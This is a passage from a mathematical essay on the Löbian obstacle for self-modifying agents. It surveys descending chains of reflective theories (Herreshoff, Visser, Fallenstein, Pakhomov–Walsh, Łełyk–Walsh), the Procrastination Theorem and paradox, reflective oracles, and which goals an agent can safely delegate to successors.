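Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents another proof, which Will Sawin found with contributions from Fallenstein at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It also uses Löb's theorem, and shows that a circular definition of this kind has only one solution, in the sense that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Now suppose every Tₙ is inconsistent. PA with the soundness scheme for an inconsistent theory is also inconsistent, so this sequence satisfies the naive definition and is therefore the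 only solution.

### Herreshoff's repair

The collapse lemma applies only if B proves for all n at once that Uₙ proves the next theory consistent. Marcello Herreshoff avoided this by making each theory's trust conditional. The condition for Tₙ is C(n), the statement that n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZF. We assume from here on that ZF is consistent, so PA proves each C(n) but not "for every n, C(n)".

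Herreshoff's Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

C(n) → for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

For any particular n, Tₙ verifies C(n) by calculation and derives uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. An agent reasoning in Tₙ can therefore complete the Löbian argument for a successor reasoning in Tₙ₊₁. That successor can do the same for one reasoning in Tₙ₊₂, and so on without end.

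We still have to show that the theories are consistent. The proof begins inside ZF and considers what would happen if ZF were inconsistent.

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number that codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF.
2. Then C(m) is false, and PA refutes it by calculation. So PA proves every axiom of Tₘ, and Tₘ has exactly the theorems of PA, which are true.
3. The extra axioms of Tₘ₋₁ imply only that what Tₘ proves is true, which is correct, so Tₘ₋₁ is sound. The same argument applies to Tₘ₋₂ and all the theories before it, down to T₀. (ZF can carry out this step because it can define truth for arithmetic.)
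4. So T₀ is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent". Now we reason outside ZF and suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. Then "T₀ is inconsistent" is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF proves it. But then ZF also proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. So T₀ is consistent.

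The later theories are consistent because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. If Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, and φ follows in Tₙ by reflection. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ does not prove, so each agent in the chain has a strictly weaker theory than its parent.

Visser's *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988) already contained essentially this construction. It gives a sequence of consistent theories that a program can list, in which each theory proves uniform reflection for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof, Tₙ has its reflection axioms if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and a weak fragment of PA replaces PA. Visser writes that descending hierarchies "rest on presumption", whereas ascending hierarchies like Feferman's develop as someone continues to reflect on what they already accept.

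### The agents expect their line to end

Herreshoff's theories are consistent, but they are not sound, because each proves that ZF is inconsistent. We show this by applying the collapse lemma with B = PA + Con(ZF) and Uₙ = Tₙ + Con(ZF).

1. Con(ZF) is the sentence "for every n, C(n)", so Uₙ proves C(n). It can then use the reflection axioms of Tₙ, including "if Tₙ₊₁ proves ¬Con(ZF), then ¬Con(ZF)".
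2. Con(ZF) is an axiom of Uₙ, so Uₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove ¬Con(ZF). This means that Tₙ₊₁ + Con(ZF) is consistent, which is Con(Uₙ₊₁).
3. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once. By the collapse lemma, PA + Con(ZF) proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent.

Since PA + Con(ZF) is sound, every Uₙ is inconsistent, which means that Tₙ proves ¬Con(ZF). So T₀ proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and also proves that C(m) fails for some m. T₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent, as is every later theory in the sequence.

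T₀ also proves that if C(m) fails, Tₘ is no stronger than PA. An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore expects that one of its successors will have only PA, and so will be unable to approve any other agent by the same argument. It cannot identify that successor, because it proves C(n) for each particular n. Every later agent in the line has the same false expectation.

In every model of T₀, the number m that supposedly codes a contradiction in ZF is nonstandard. In such a model, T₀ is PA with uniform reflection added m times, and each successor has one round fewer. Since m is larger than every standard number, no real successor gets down to zero rounds.

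This false belief can also affect what the agents do. Like the agent that used PA + ¬Con(PA), they would switch on a machine that rings a bell when it finds a contradiction, in this case one in ZF.

### Herreshoff's sequence and Weaver's impossibility proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed that this sequence satisfies their requirement of reflectively coherent quantified belief. Weaver proved that no consistent theory of this kind satisfies it, but the two results are about different rules. In Weaver's, a single theory generalises from its own proofs.

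Herreshoff's sequence satisfies a rule with two theories:

*Whenever Tₙ proves "for every x, Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)", Tₙ also proves "for every x, φ(x)".*

This follows directly from uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Weaver's argument does not apply to it. Let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of ⊥ in T₀". If x did code such a proof, T₀ would prove everything, including A(x), but T₁ is weaker than T₀ and might still be consistent, so the argument does not show that T₁ proves A(x). T₀ also cannot prove "for every x, T₁ proves A(x)" in some other way, because the rule would then give a proof of Con(T₀) in T₀.

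An agent in the sequence can generalise from what its successor can prove in every case, but not from what it can itself prove in every case. The original requirement concerned an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, so Herreshoff's sequence does not meet it in that form.

### The Procrastination Theorem

We might hope that a better choice of condition would give an endless chain without false theorems. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that this is impossible as long as each theory proves the full soundness scheme for the next. Their result is the Procrastination Theorem, named after a story in which every agent leaves a task to its successor and nobody ever does it. We can state it in terms of models:

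*Let a program list theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which contains PA and proves every instance of the soundness scheme for the next. Then the standard model is not a model of any Tₙ.*

Every model of such a theory is therefore nonstandard. For the proof, let D be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ contains PA and proves every instance of the soundness scheme for Tₙ₊₁". D is true by assumption. We apply the collapse lemma with B = PA + D and Uₙ = Tₙ + D.

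1. Reason in PA + D, and let n be any number. By D, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves ¬D, then ¬D".
2. D is an axiom of Uₙ, so Uₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove ¬D. This is Con(Uₙ₊₁).
3. By the collapse lemma, PA + D proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent. Since PA and D are both true, every Uₙ really is inconsistent.
4. So Tₙ proves ¬D. But D is true in the standard model, so the standard model is not a model of Tₙ.

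The proof shows that every theory in such a chain proves the same false theorem, ¬D, which states that somewhere in the sequence a theory lacks part of PA or fails to prove some instance of soundness for the next. The false expectation of Herreshoff's agents therefore does not depend on his condition C(n). It arises in any endless line of agents with this much trust in their successors.

### Sound theories that prove only consistency

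An endless chain of sound theories is possible if each theory proves less about the next. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein constructed one at the same December 2013 workshop. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Fₙ as PA with a single extra axiom:

C(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁).

Here C(n) refers to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. For each particular n, Fₙ verifies C(n) and so proves Con(Fₙ₊₁).

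The proof that Herreshoff's theories are consistent also works for these. If ZFC were inconsistent and m were the smallest number coding a contradiction in it, Fₘ would have the theorems of PA, Fₘ₋₁ those of PA + Con(PA), and so on. F₀ would be the result of adding a consistency statement to PA m times, and ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent. As before, it follows that F₀ is consistent if ZFC is. If Fₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Fₙ would prove both Con(Fₙ₊₁) and its negation, so Fₙ would be inconsistent too. Since F₀ is consistent, all the later theories are as well. The extra axiom of every Fₙ is therefore true, so every Fₙ is sound.

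The collapse lemma shows that Herreshoff's theories prove ¬Con(ZFC), but it does not apply to Fₙ. It would apply if Fₙ + Con(ZFC) proved that Fₙ₊₁ does not prove ¬Con(ZFC). Fₙ, however, proves only that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence such as ¬Con(ZFC).

Since consistency is equivalent to uniform reflection for Π1 sentences, an agent reasoning in Fₙ can conclude that every Π1 theorem of Fₙ₊₁ is true. This is enough for the Löbian argument if the statement the successor has to prove is Π1, as it can be for a goal such as never destroying the world.

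ZFC is not essential. Fallenstein notes that C(n) could instead be "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in F₀". If F₀ were then inconsistent, it would have the theorems of one of the theories PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, where each adds the consistency of the one before. So anyone who believes that every PAₙ is consistent can accept the whole sequence as consistent.

The agents still become weaker, since Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ proves and also proves Con(Fₙ₊₁). Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited when strength is measured by proof-theoretic ordinal. These ordinals never increase along the chain and cannot decrease infinitely often, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectures that they all equal the ordinal of PA.

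The conjecture is correct under the most common definition, which takes a theory's ordinal to be the least upper bound of the lengths of the simple computable well-orderings that the theory proves to be well-orderings. Walsh points out that adding true sentences of a class that includes all of arithmetic leaves this ordinal unchanged. Each Fₙ differs from PA by one true arithmetical sentence, so it has the same ordinal as PA. The ordinal is therefore too coarse to reflect the loss of a consistency statement at each step.

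### No proof covers all the links

Haim Gaifman had asked much earlier whether a program could list consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered the question, and Smoryński's 1985 book records the answer. As Łełyk and Walsh state it, the theorem has two halves:

- A program can list sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each containing PA and proving Con(Tₙ₊₁).
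- No program can list consistent theories containing PA for which PA proves "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

The negative half is the special case of the collapse lemma where B is PA. If PA proves that every link in the chain holds, it also proves that all the theories are inconsistent. Since PA is sound, the theories are inconsistent.

Here too, a theory proves every instance of a general claim but not the claim itself. PA proves each sentence "Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁)", because each is a true Σ1 sentence, but it does not prove the general sentence "for every n, Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁)". The obvious proof would need C(n) for every n, which is Con(ZFC).

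F₀ does not prove the general sentence either. The theory ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. This theory proves the axioms of F₀, by the consistency proof above, and it also proves that the chain breaks. If m is the smallest number coding a contradiction in ZFC, then Fₘ has only the theorems of PA, and PA does not prove Con(Fₘ₊₁), because Fₘ₊₁ contains PA. So F₀ cannot prove that the chain never breaks. It also cannot prove that the chain breaks, because F₀ is sound and the chain in fact never breaks.

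An agent that reasons in F₀ can therefore approve its successor and can check that any particular later agent will be able to approve the next. It cannot settle whether the chain continues forever, whereas an agent in Herreshoff's sequence mistakenly concludes that the chain will end. Someone who accepts Con(ZFC) can prove that Fallenstein's chain never breaks, but the agents in the chain cannot.

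### Between consistency and soundness

Many degrees of trust lie between consistency and full soundness. A theory is k-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πk sentence, or equivalently, if every Σk sentence it proves is true. For k = 0, this is ordinary consistency. The higher k is, the more each theory in the chain has to prove about the next.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) found in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that a program can list an endless chain of 1-consistent theories, each proving that the next is 1-consistent, but that no program can do the same for 2-consistency.

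The negative result strengthens the Procrastination Theorem, because a sound theory is also 2-consistent. In the proof of that theorem, we used soundness only for ¬D. D is Π2, because it has the form "for every number there is a proof of a certain kind". The proof therefore only needs Tₙ to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh use a slightly different argument that removes the first theory from the sequence. Below we give their argument for theories that contain PA, although their result covers much weaker theories.

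1. Let E be the sentence "some program lists theories containing PA such that the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent". Reason in PA + E, and let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be such a sequence.
2. Remove T₀. Each remaining theory still contains PA and proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence about the shorter sequence, so it is consistent with T₀.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁, the first theory of the shorter sequence, is 2-consistent. So T₀ is consistent with the statement that the shorter sequence satisfies E, and therefore with E itself.
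4. Since T₀ contains PA, PA + E is consistent.

PA + E thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Since PA is true, E must be false, and no such sequence exists.

The chain for 1-consistency uses a countdown from a nonstandard number, like the one in the models of Herreshoff's theories. It involves two fragments of PA. Elementary arithmetic is a weak fragment with exponentiation, and IΣ2 has induction only for Σ2 formulas. Let φₙ be the following sentence:

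*Some p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and adding 1-consistency to elementary arithmetic p − n times gives a 1-consistent theory.*

Let Tₙ be elementary arithmetic with φₙ as an axiom. The first half of φₙ is false, because IΣ2 proves only true sentences. The theory Tₙ can check that each number up to n does not code a proof of the kind described, so it proves that p is larger than n. Then p − n is one more than p − (n + 1). The last of the p − n rounds added the statement that p − (n + 1) rounds give a 1-consistent theory. According to φₙ, the theory with this statement is 1-consistent. It stays 1-consistent when we add the other facts about p, which are simple enough to count as Π1 truths. The result includes φₙ₊₁, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent.

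Although φₙ is false, all the Σ1 theorems of Tₙ are true. Pakhomov and Walsh show this with a version of Gödel's second theorem for 1-consistency. IΣ2 is 1-consistent, so by this theorem it remains 1-consistent if we add the false axiom that it isn't 1-consistent. The resulting theory proves every φₙ, because IΣ2 proves that any number of rounds gives a 1-consistent theory. Therefore Tₙ proves no false Σ1 sentence. It does prove the false Σ2 sentence that IΣ2 is not 1-consistent, and the theorem about 2-consistency implies that some error of this kind is unavoidable.

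Pakhomov and Walsh also consider theories that refer to sets of numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set X, A(X)", where the quantifiers in A range only over numbers. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. There is no endless chain, whether or not a program can list it, in which every theory contains ACA₀, is Π¹₁-sound, and proves that the next theory is Π¹₁-sound. The proof again removes the first theory. It doesn't need a program to list the chain because a set of numbers can code the whole sequence, and the theories can express "there is a set that codes such a sequence".

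Pakhomov and Walsh use this result to assign an ordinal rank to every theory that contains ACA₀ and whose Π¹₁ theorems are all true. For many of these theories, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. The result also helps to explain why the theories that mathematicians actually use seem never to form an endless chain for consistency, a pattern that logicians have observed but not proved. Walsh notes that all the known chains of this kind use self-reference or similar devices. An agent that chose its successors' theories only from those that mathematicians use would apparently run out of weaker theories after finitely many steps.

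### Chains that are harder to describe

The theorem about 2-consistency assumes that a program lists the theories. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked what happens if the program can also consult an oracle, which answers questions no ordinary program can decide, such as whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh showed in December 2025 that the outcome depends on how an arithmetical formula describes the sequence and on what it means for a theory to prove something about "the next one".

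A formula can describe the sequence in two ways. It may specify directly which sentences are axioms of each Tₙ, or it may specify, for each n, the code number of a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ. If the formula τ(n, x) specifies programs, "Tₙ proves that the next theory is k-consistent" has two readings:

- On the uniform reading, Tₙ proves "for every x, if τ(n + 1, x), then program x lists a k-consistent theory".
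- On the non-uniform reading, Tₙ proves "program e lists a k-consistent theory", where e is the program that τ actually specifies for n + 1.

On the uniform reading, Tₙ refers to the next theory by its place in the sequence, while on the non-uniform reading it refers directly to that theory's program, e, and need not mention the sequence. The difference doesn't matter if an ordinary program generates the sequence, because Tₙ can prove that this program outputs e next. If the sequence is harder to describe, Tₙ may be unable to prove that e comes next.

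The table gives the main results for theories that contain PA. In it, k is at least 2 unless stated otherwise.

| What the formula specifies | Reading | An endless chain exists | No endless chain exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Uniform | for some Π(k−1) formula | for any Σ(k−1) formula |
| Programs | Uniform | for some Πk formula | for any Σk formula |
| Programs | Non-uniform | for k = 0, with an ordinary program | for any Σk formula, if each Tₙ proves that τ specifies a next program |

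On the non-uniform reading, there is also an endless chain for k = 1 over elementary arithmetic, which Pakhomov and Walsh constructed. In the uniform cases, the definition of a chain already requires each Tₙ to prove that the formula specifies something for n + 1.

For 2-consistency, the answer in the table to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question depends on whether the formula specifies axioms or programs. If it specifies axioms, there is a chain with a Π1 formula, and a halting oracle can decide every case of that formula. If it specifies programs, a halting oracle is not enough on the uniform reading, because any sequence computable with one has a Σ2 description. A stronger oracle, which decides Σ2 and Π2 sentences, is enough.

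Łełyk and Walsh obtain the positive results by extending Visser's construction. Let S be a strong, k-consistent theory. If no number up to n codes a proof in S of a false Σk sentence, Tₙ is PA plus the statement that the next theory is k-consistent. Otherwise Tₙ is just PA. The condition holds for every n, but for k ≥ 1 no ordinary program can check in general whether a Σk sentence is false. This makes the description of the sequence more complicated than in Visser's case. To reduce the description to a Π(k−1) formula, Łełyk and Walsh replace the extra axiom with a conjunction of copies of itself, long enough for its length to encode the information needed to check the condition.

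Because the proviso always holds, each Tₙ in the simpler version of this construction is really PA with one extra sentence, so an ordinary program could list the axioms of all the theories. This does not contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because the theories refer to one another through the complicated formula. If, from some point on, every Tₙ could prove that the formula and the program give the same axioms for Tₙ₊₁, the rest of the sequence would be a chain of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh rule out for 2-consistency. So infinitely many of the theories cannot prove that the two descriptions agree.

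A parent agent building a successor has to choose specific code, so it needs a result about a specific program. A proof that "whatever theory the formula describes next is 2-consistent" does not let the parent approve a piece of code unless it can also prove that the code uses that theory. If each agent's program determines which successor it builds, an ordinary program can generate the whole sequence by working out each successor in turn. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem then applies, so the agents cannot all use 2-consistent theories and prove that their successors do too.

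## Judging a successor's plans: which goals can be delegated

How much a parent has to prove about its successor's theory depends on when it judges the successor's plans and what goal those plans serve, so it doesn't always have to prove that the theory is 2-consistent.

### Checking on delivery and approving in advance

Suppose the successor can only give advice. It proposes an action b and sends a proof of ok(b) in the parent's theory T. The parent checks the proof and, if it is correct, takes the action itself. Pointwise self-trust is enough here, because the parent then has its own proof of ok(b) and does not have to trust proofs it has not seen. If the successor is to act alone, the parent has to approve all of the successor's actions beforehand, which requires the general claim "for every b, □ok(b) → ok(b)".

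To check the successor's proofs, the parent must read every line of each one and delay the action until it has finished. It must also stay in contact with the successor and keep control of its actions. If the successor reasons in a theory T′ that is stronger than T, checking may not be enough. The parent can confirm that it has received a correct proof in T′, but to conclude ok(b) it also needs a reason to believe what T′ proves.

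When an agent rewrites itself, no separate parent remains to do the checking. Fallenstein and Soares count even an unchanged agent as a successor, because in their model an action determines both what the agent does to the world and the next state of its program. A parent that plans to check proofs tomorrow is therefore relying on tomorrow's version of itself. It can accept each proof when the time comes, but to prove today that the plan will achieve G, it needs a general claim about the proofs it will accept tomorrow.

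The online essay *Working through a small tiling result* tries a compromise, in which the parent proves only that every later successor will come with a proof. Its programs answer whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept a given program Y as their successor. We want every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate, and we call a program safe if this holds for all chains that start from it.

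The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is safe, but it cannot accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy safe, it would have to prove "if Y is provably safe, then Y is safe" for every Y, including a program that refuses chocolate. For that program, the statement amounts to the consistency of the proof system, which the system cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

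The essay replaces "safe" with a weaker property:

*X is good if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is good).*

The definition refers to itself only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. Suppose the program accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove the trivial statement "for every Y, if □(Y is good), then □(Y is good)".

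Someone who believes that T is sound can conclude that a good program is also safe. The program takes the chocolate, any successor it accepts is provably good and therefore good, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor. The program cannot conclude this in T, because it cannot infer there that a successor is good from the fact that it is provably good. The test is also no evidence that T is sound. The same sentence is just as trivial in PA + 0 = 1, and a program that used this theory would accept a successor that refuses chocolate.

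Another weakness, according to the essay, is that the method works only when the successor's test matches the definition almost exactly. Suppose a successor accepts Y when it finds a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists. To accept this successor, the first program would have to prove □□(Y is good) → □(Y is good) for every Y, and it cannot.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could make the general claim about its successors might make worse decisions than one that could not. Yudkowsky described an example in a 2013 technical report, and Fallenstein and Soares present a version of it. In it, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or defer the same choice to the next step.

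We can treat each step as having its own agent, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let P(n) be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button". Agent n searches for a proof of P(n + 1) in its theory Tₙ. If it finds one within a time limit, it leaves the button alone. Otherwise, it presses the button. The rule looks reasonable, since pressing always achieves the goal, and not pressing achieves it whenever P(n + 1) is true.

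Suppose that each agent trusts the next one's theory. Agent n reasons in Tₙ as follows.

1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof of P(n + 2) in Tₙ₊₁. (This is how its program works.)
2. If it presses, P(n + 1) is true.
3. **If Tₙ₊₁ proves P(n + 2), then P(n + 2) is true. (Agent n trusts Tₙ₊₁.)**
4. If P(n + 2) is true, so is P(n + 1).
5. Therefore P(n + 1) is true in either case.

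Agent n now has its proof and leaves the button unpressed. If the time limits are long enough, agent n + 1 finds the same argument about agent n + 2 and does the same, as does every later agent, so no agent ever presses the button.

Line 3 is the false step. Agent n + 1 does have a proof of P(n + 2), but that proof relies on agent n + 2 having a correct proof of P(n + 3), and so on. Each agent shows that its conclusion is true if the next agent's is, which is like an induction with no base case.

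Only the infinite plan of always leaving the button fails, so nothing goes visibly wrong at any finite step. For every k, the plan "leave the button k times, then press it" achieves the goal. Over any finite number of steps, the agents' actual behaviour matches one of these successful plans, and agent k could still achieve the goal by pressing.

T₀ is ω-inconsistent in this situation. It can simulate each agent's program, so it proves "agent 0 does not press", "agent 1 does not press" and so on, with a separate proof for each agent. It also proves P(1), which states that some agent does press.

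### How much trust the paradox needs

For this argument, agent n needs only one instance of the soundness scheme, □P(n + 2) → P(n + 2), where □ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. Since P(n + 2) is Σ1, it is enough for Tₙ to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. Agent n must also be able to verify from the next agent's code which theory that agent uses, that its search stops at the time limit, and that it presses if the search fails. It doesn't have to examine any later agent's code.

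If all the agents use the same theory T, Löb's theorem applies to line 3, so T proves it only if T already proves P(n + 2). Fallenstein and Soares consider the case where T is ZFC. The derivation fails, so the agent cannot justify leaving the button unpressed and takes its default action, which is to press it. They conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

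Agents that use Herreshoff's theories procrastinate, given suitable time limits. Each Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁, so line 3 is available at every step. T₀ proves that some agent presses the button, so one does in every model of T₀, but that agent has a nonstandard number and corresponds to no real agent. The Procrastination Theorem extends this diagnosis to every infinite chain of theories in which each theory proves the soundness scheme for the next.

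If T₀ is 1-consistent, however, the agents cannot all leave the button unpressed. Agent 0 leaves it only after proving the Σ1 sentence P(1). A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 sentence, so if agent 0 leaves it, some later agent presses it. This holds even for Pakhomov and Walsh's endless chain, in which every theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. Each Tₙ in the chain proves P(n + 1), but whatever program sets the time limits, some agent runs out of time before finding its proof and presses the button. If every agent found its proof, none would press, and T₀ would have proved P(1) even though it was false.

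### The same paradox with reflective oracles

Fallenstein and Soares note that the informal argument depends very little on formal proof. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and it procrastinates in almost the same way. Jessica Taylor later found the problem in agents that use a reflective oracle, a device derived from that system.

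A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. Given a program M and a number p, it reports whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. This freedom lets it avoid contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite of the answer.

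Taylor defines two programs for each agent. Aᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses the button. Bᵢ is supposed to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses it, so it combines Aᵢ with Bᵢ₊₁:

Bᵢ = Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁.

Bᵢ uses the oracle to draw a random bit with the right probability, because running Bᵢ₊₁, which would in turn run Bᵢ₊₂, might never stop. Bᵢ asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it repeats the procedure with a threshold of one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. This takes two rounds on average.

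Agent i must press the button if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. If the probability is exactly 1, it may press or not. Suppose Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. Then so does Bᵢ₊₁, because Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does. So agent i must press, which makes Bᵢ output 1 with probability 1 and contradicts the assumption. Therefore every Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1, so every agent may leave the button unpressed. An oracle under which no agent ever presses satisfies all the conditions.

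The oracle is right about the programs here, since Bᵢ does output 1, taking its answer from the oracle's statement about Bᵢ₊₁. But if nobody presses, the equations for the Bs hold both when every Bᵢ is 0 and when every Bᵢ is 1, and only the first solution matches what Taylor intended. Bᵢ therefore no longer indicates whether anyone presses. The version with proofs fails differently, because there the sentence P(n) has a definite meaning and the theory is wrong about it.

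### Goals sorted by logical form

The paradox concerns the goal that something happens at some time, with no deadline. Other goals need less trust. Suppose that the environment is computable and that a finite calculation decides whether the successor takes a given action b. Then, for each goal G in the following table, the sentence ok(b), "if the successor takes b, then G", has the same logical form as G.

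| Goal | Form | What the parent must prove about the successor's theory | Is there an endless chain of theories with this property, each proving it of the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never happens | Π1 | It is consistent | Yes, even with sound theories |
| It happens eventually | Σ1 | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| It keeps happening | Π2 | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| From some time on, it never happens | Σ2 | It is 2-consistent | No, if a program lists the theories |

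The third column gives what a parent needs to accept every conclusion of that form. For one goal, a few instances of the soundness scheme may be enough.

Some goals require that an event never happen. Suppose a successor that reasons in PA will control the gates of a reservoir that must never overflow. Its parent, which reasons in PA + Con(PA), can argue as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves "if the successor takes b, the reservoir never overflows", but the successor takes b and the reservoir overflows at some time t.
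2. A calculation that simulates the reservoir up to t confirms both facts, so PA proves them.
3. PA then proves a contradiction, which Con(PA) rules out.

So the reservoir won't overflow, whatever action the successor justifies in this way. Step 2 is possible if, as Fallenstein specifies, the world can do only a bounded amount of computation before time t, because a finite calculation then decides the statement "no overflow before t".

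The same parent could even hand the gates to a successor that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA), since PA proves that this theory is consistent if PA is. That successor would wait for a bell that never rings, but whenever it proves that something never happens, it is right.

Procrastination is impossible with such a goal because any failure happens at a definite time, so the whole plan succeeds if every finite stretch of it does.

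**It happens eventually.** Now the successor is a courier that must deliver a letter, with no deadline. Consistency is no longer enough, because a courier that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) might plan to set out when the bell rings, and it would never leave.

The parent therefore has to know that the courier's theory proves no false Σ1 sentences. If the courier reasons in PA, a parent that reasons in PA with the axiom "PA is 1-consistent" can approve it. By Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, no set of true Π1 sentences could replace this axiom, so no number of true consistency statements would be enough.

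Alternatively, the parent could let the courier choose a deadline, but require it to write the deadline as a numeral and prove that the letter will arrive by then. A finite calculation then decides the courier's claim, so consistency is again enough.

Some goals require an event to keep happening. For example, a lighthouse must keep flashing, meaning that after every time t there is a later time at which it flashes. Delegating this goal requires no more trust than delegating the delivery of one letter, although it looks more demanding. If the successor's theory is 1-consistent and proves that the lamp will keep flashing if the successor takes b, then the lamp will indeed keep flashing if the successor takes b.

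1. Let t be any time. The successor's theory proves "if the successor takes b, the lamp flashes at some time after t".
2. This sentence is Σ1, so by 1-consistency it is true.
3. Since t was arbitrary, if the successor takes b, the lamp keeps flashing.

The difficulty is proving that the goal will be achieved at all when the work passes along an endless chain. Suppose a lighthouse has an endless series of keepers, and keeper n reasons in Fallenstein's theory Fₙ. Keeper n searches, without a time limit, for a proof in Fₙ that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. When it finds one, it flashes the lamp once and hands over to keeper n + 1.

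Each keeper finds its proof, so the lamp flashes forever. But "the lamp keeps flashing" is equivalent to "for every n, Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁)", which F₀ neither proves nor refutes. The first keeper can verify that the lamp will flash for the thousandth time but cannot prove that it will keep flashing forever. In the button example, by contrast, the agents prove that an endless plan succeeds when it actually fails.

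Some goals require that something never happen after a certain time. Mending a leaking pipe for good, for example, means that from some time on it never leaks again. A parent that wants to accept every conclusion of this form from its successor needs to know that the successor's theory is 2-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out an endless chain of agents that each know this about their successor, if a program lists the agents' theories. For one particular pipe, the agents might not need full 2-consistency if the pipe's design gives them another argument.

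### Deadlines, discounting and well-founded orders

The paradox matters even though real machines wear out and many methods of reasoning that work well in finite problems break down in infinite ones. The error appears at the first step, where Agent 0 has a proof of a false sentence and makes the wrong choice. A person who knows that all the agents are alike can see at once that if this one leaves the button unpressed, they all will. A formal model of reasoning that leads to the opposite conclusion has left something out.

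A deadline removes the problem. If an agent has to press the button by step 100, a finite calculation can determine whether the agents succeed. The agent at step 100 cannot rely on anyone later, so it presses, and the earlier agents can correctly leave the button to it. However, the designer has to choose the deadline, and agents that are indifferent to when the button is pressed may still wait until the last step.

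Discounting avoids the need for a fixed date by making later successes worth less. Suppose a press at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ. Pressing at step 0 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so agent 0 presses. Discounting also removes the unwanted solution in Taylor's equations. If nobody presses, the value at each step is half the value at the next, so the value at step 0 is at most 1/2ᵏ for every k and must therefore be 0.

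Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also changes the logical form of the goal. Their agent has to prove that an action a is at least as good as the default d, where each is worth an infinite sum of discounted utilities. The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factors have a finite total. Write S(a, m) for the discounted utility of a up to step m, and R(m) for the sum of all the discount factors after step m, which is the most that the agent could still gain. The comparison is then equivalent to:

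*For all m and k, S(a, m) + R(m) ≥ S(d, k).*

If a is at least as good as d, this holds for all m and k, because the left side is at least the full value of a and the right side is at most the full value of d. Conversely, if the inequality always holds, the full value of a cannot be less than that of d, because R(m) shrinks towards 0 as m grows. If the utilities, the discount factors and their total are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation decides each case. The statement is therefore Π1, and trust in the successor's consistency is enough. Agents that use Fallenstein's sequence can approve such successors indefinitely.

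This works only for goals that discounting does not distort. With a discounted goal, what happens after a sufficiently late step makes almost no difference. Someone who thinks it much better for a civilisation to last forever than for any finite time does not value the future this way, so replacing their goal with a discounted one changes the problem instead of solving it.

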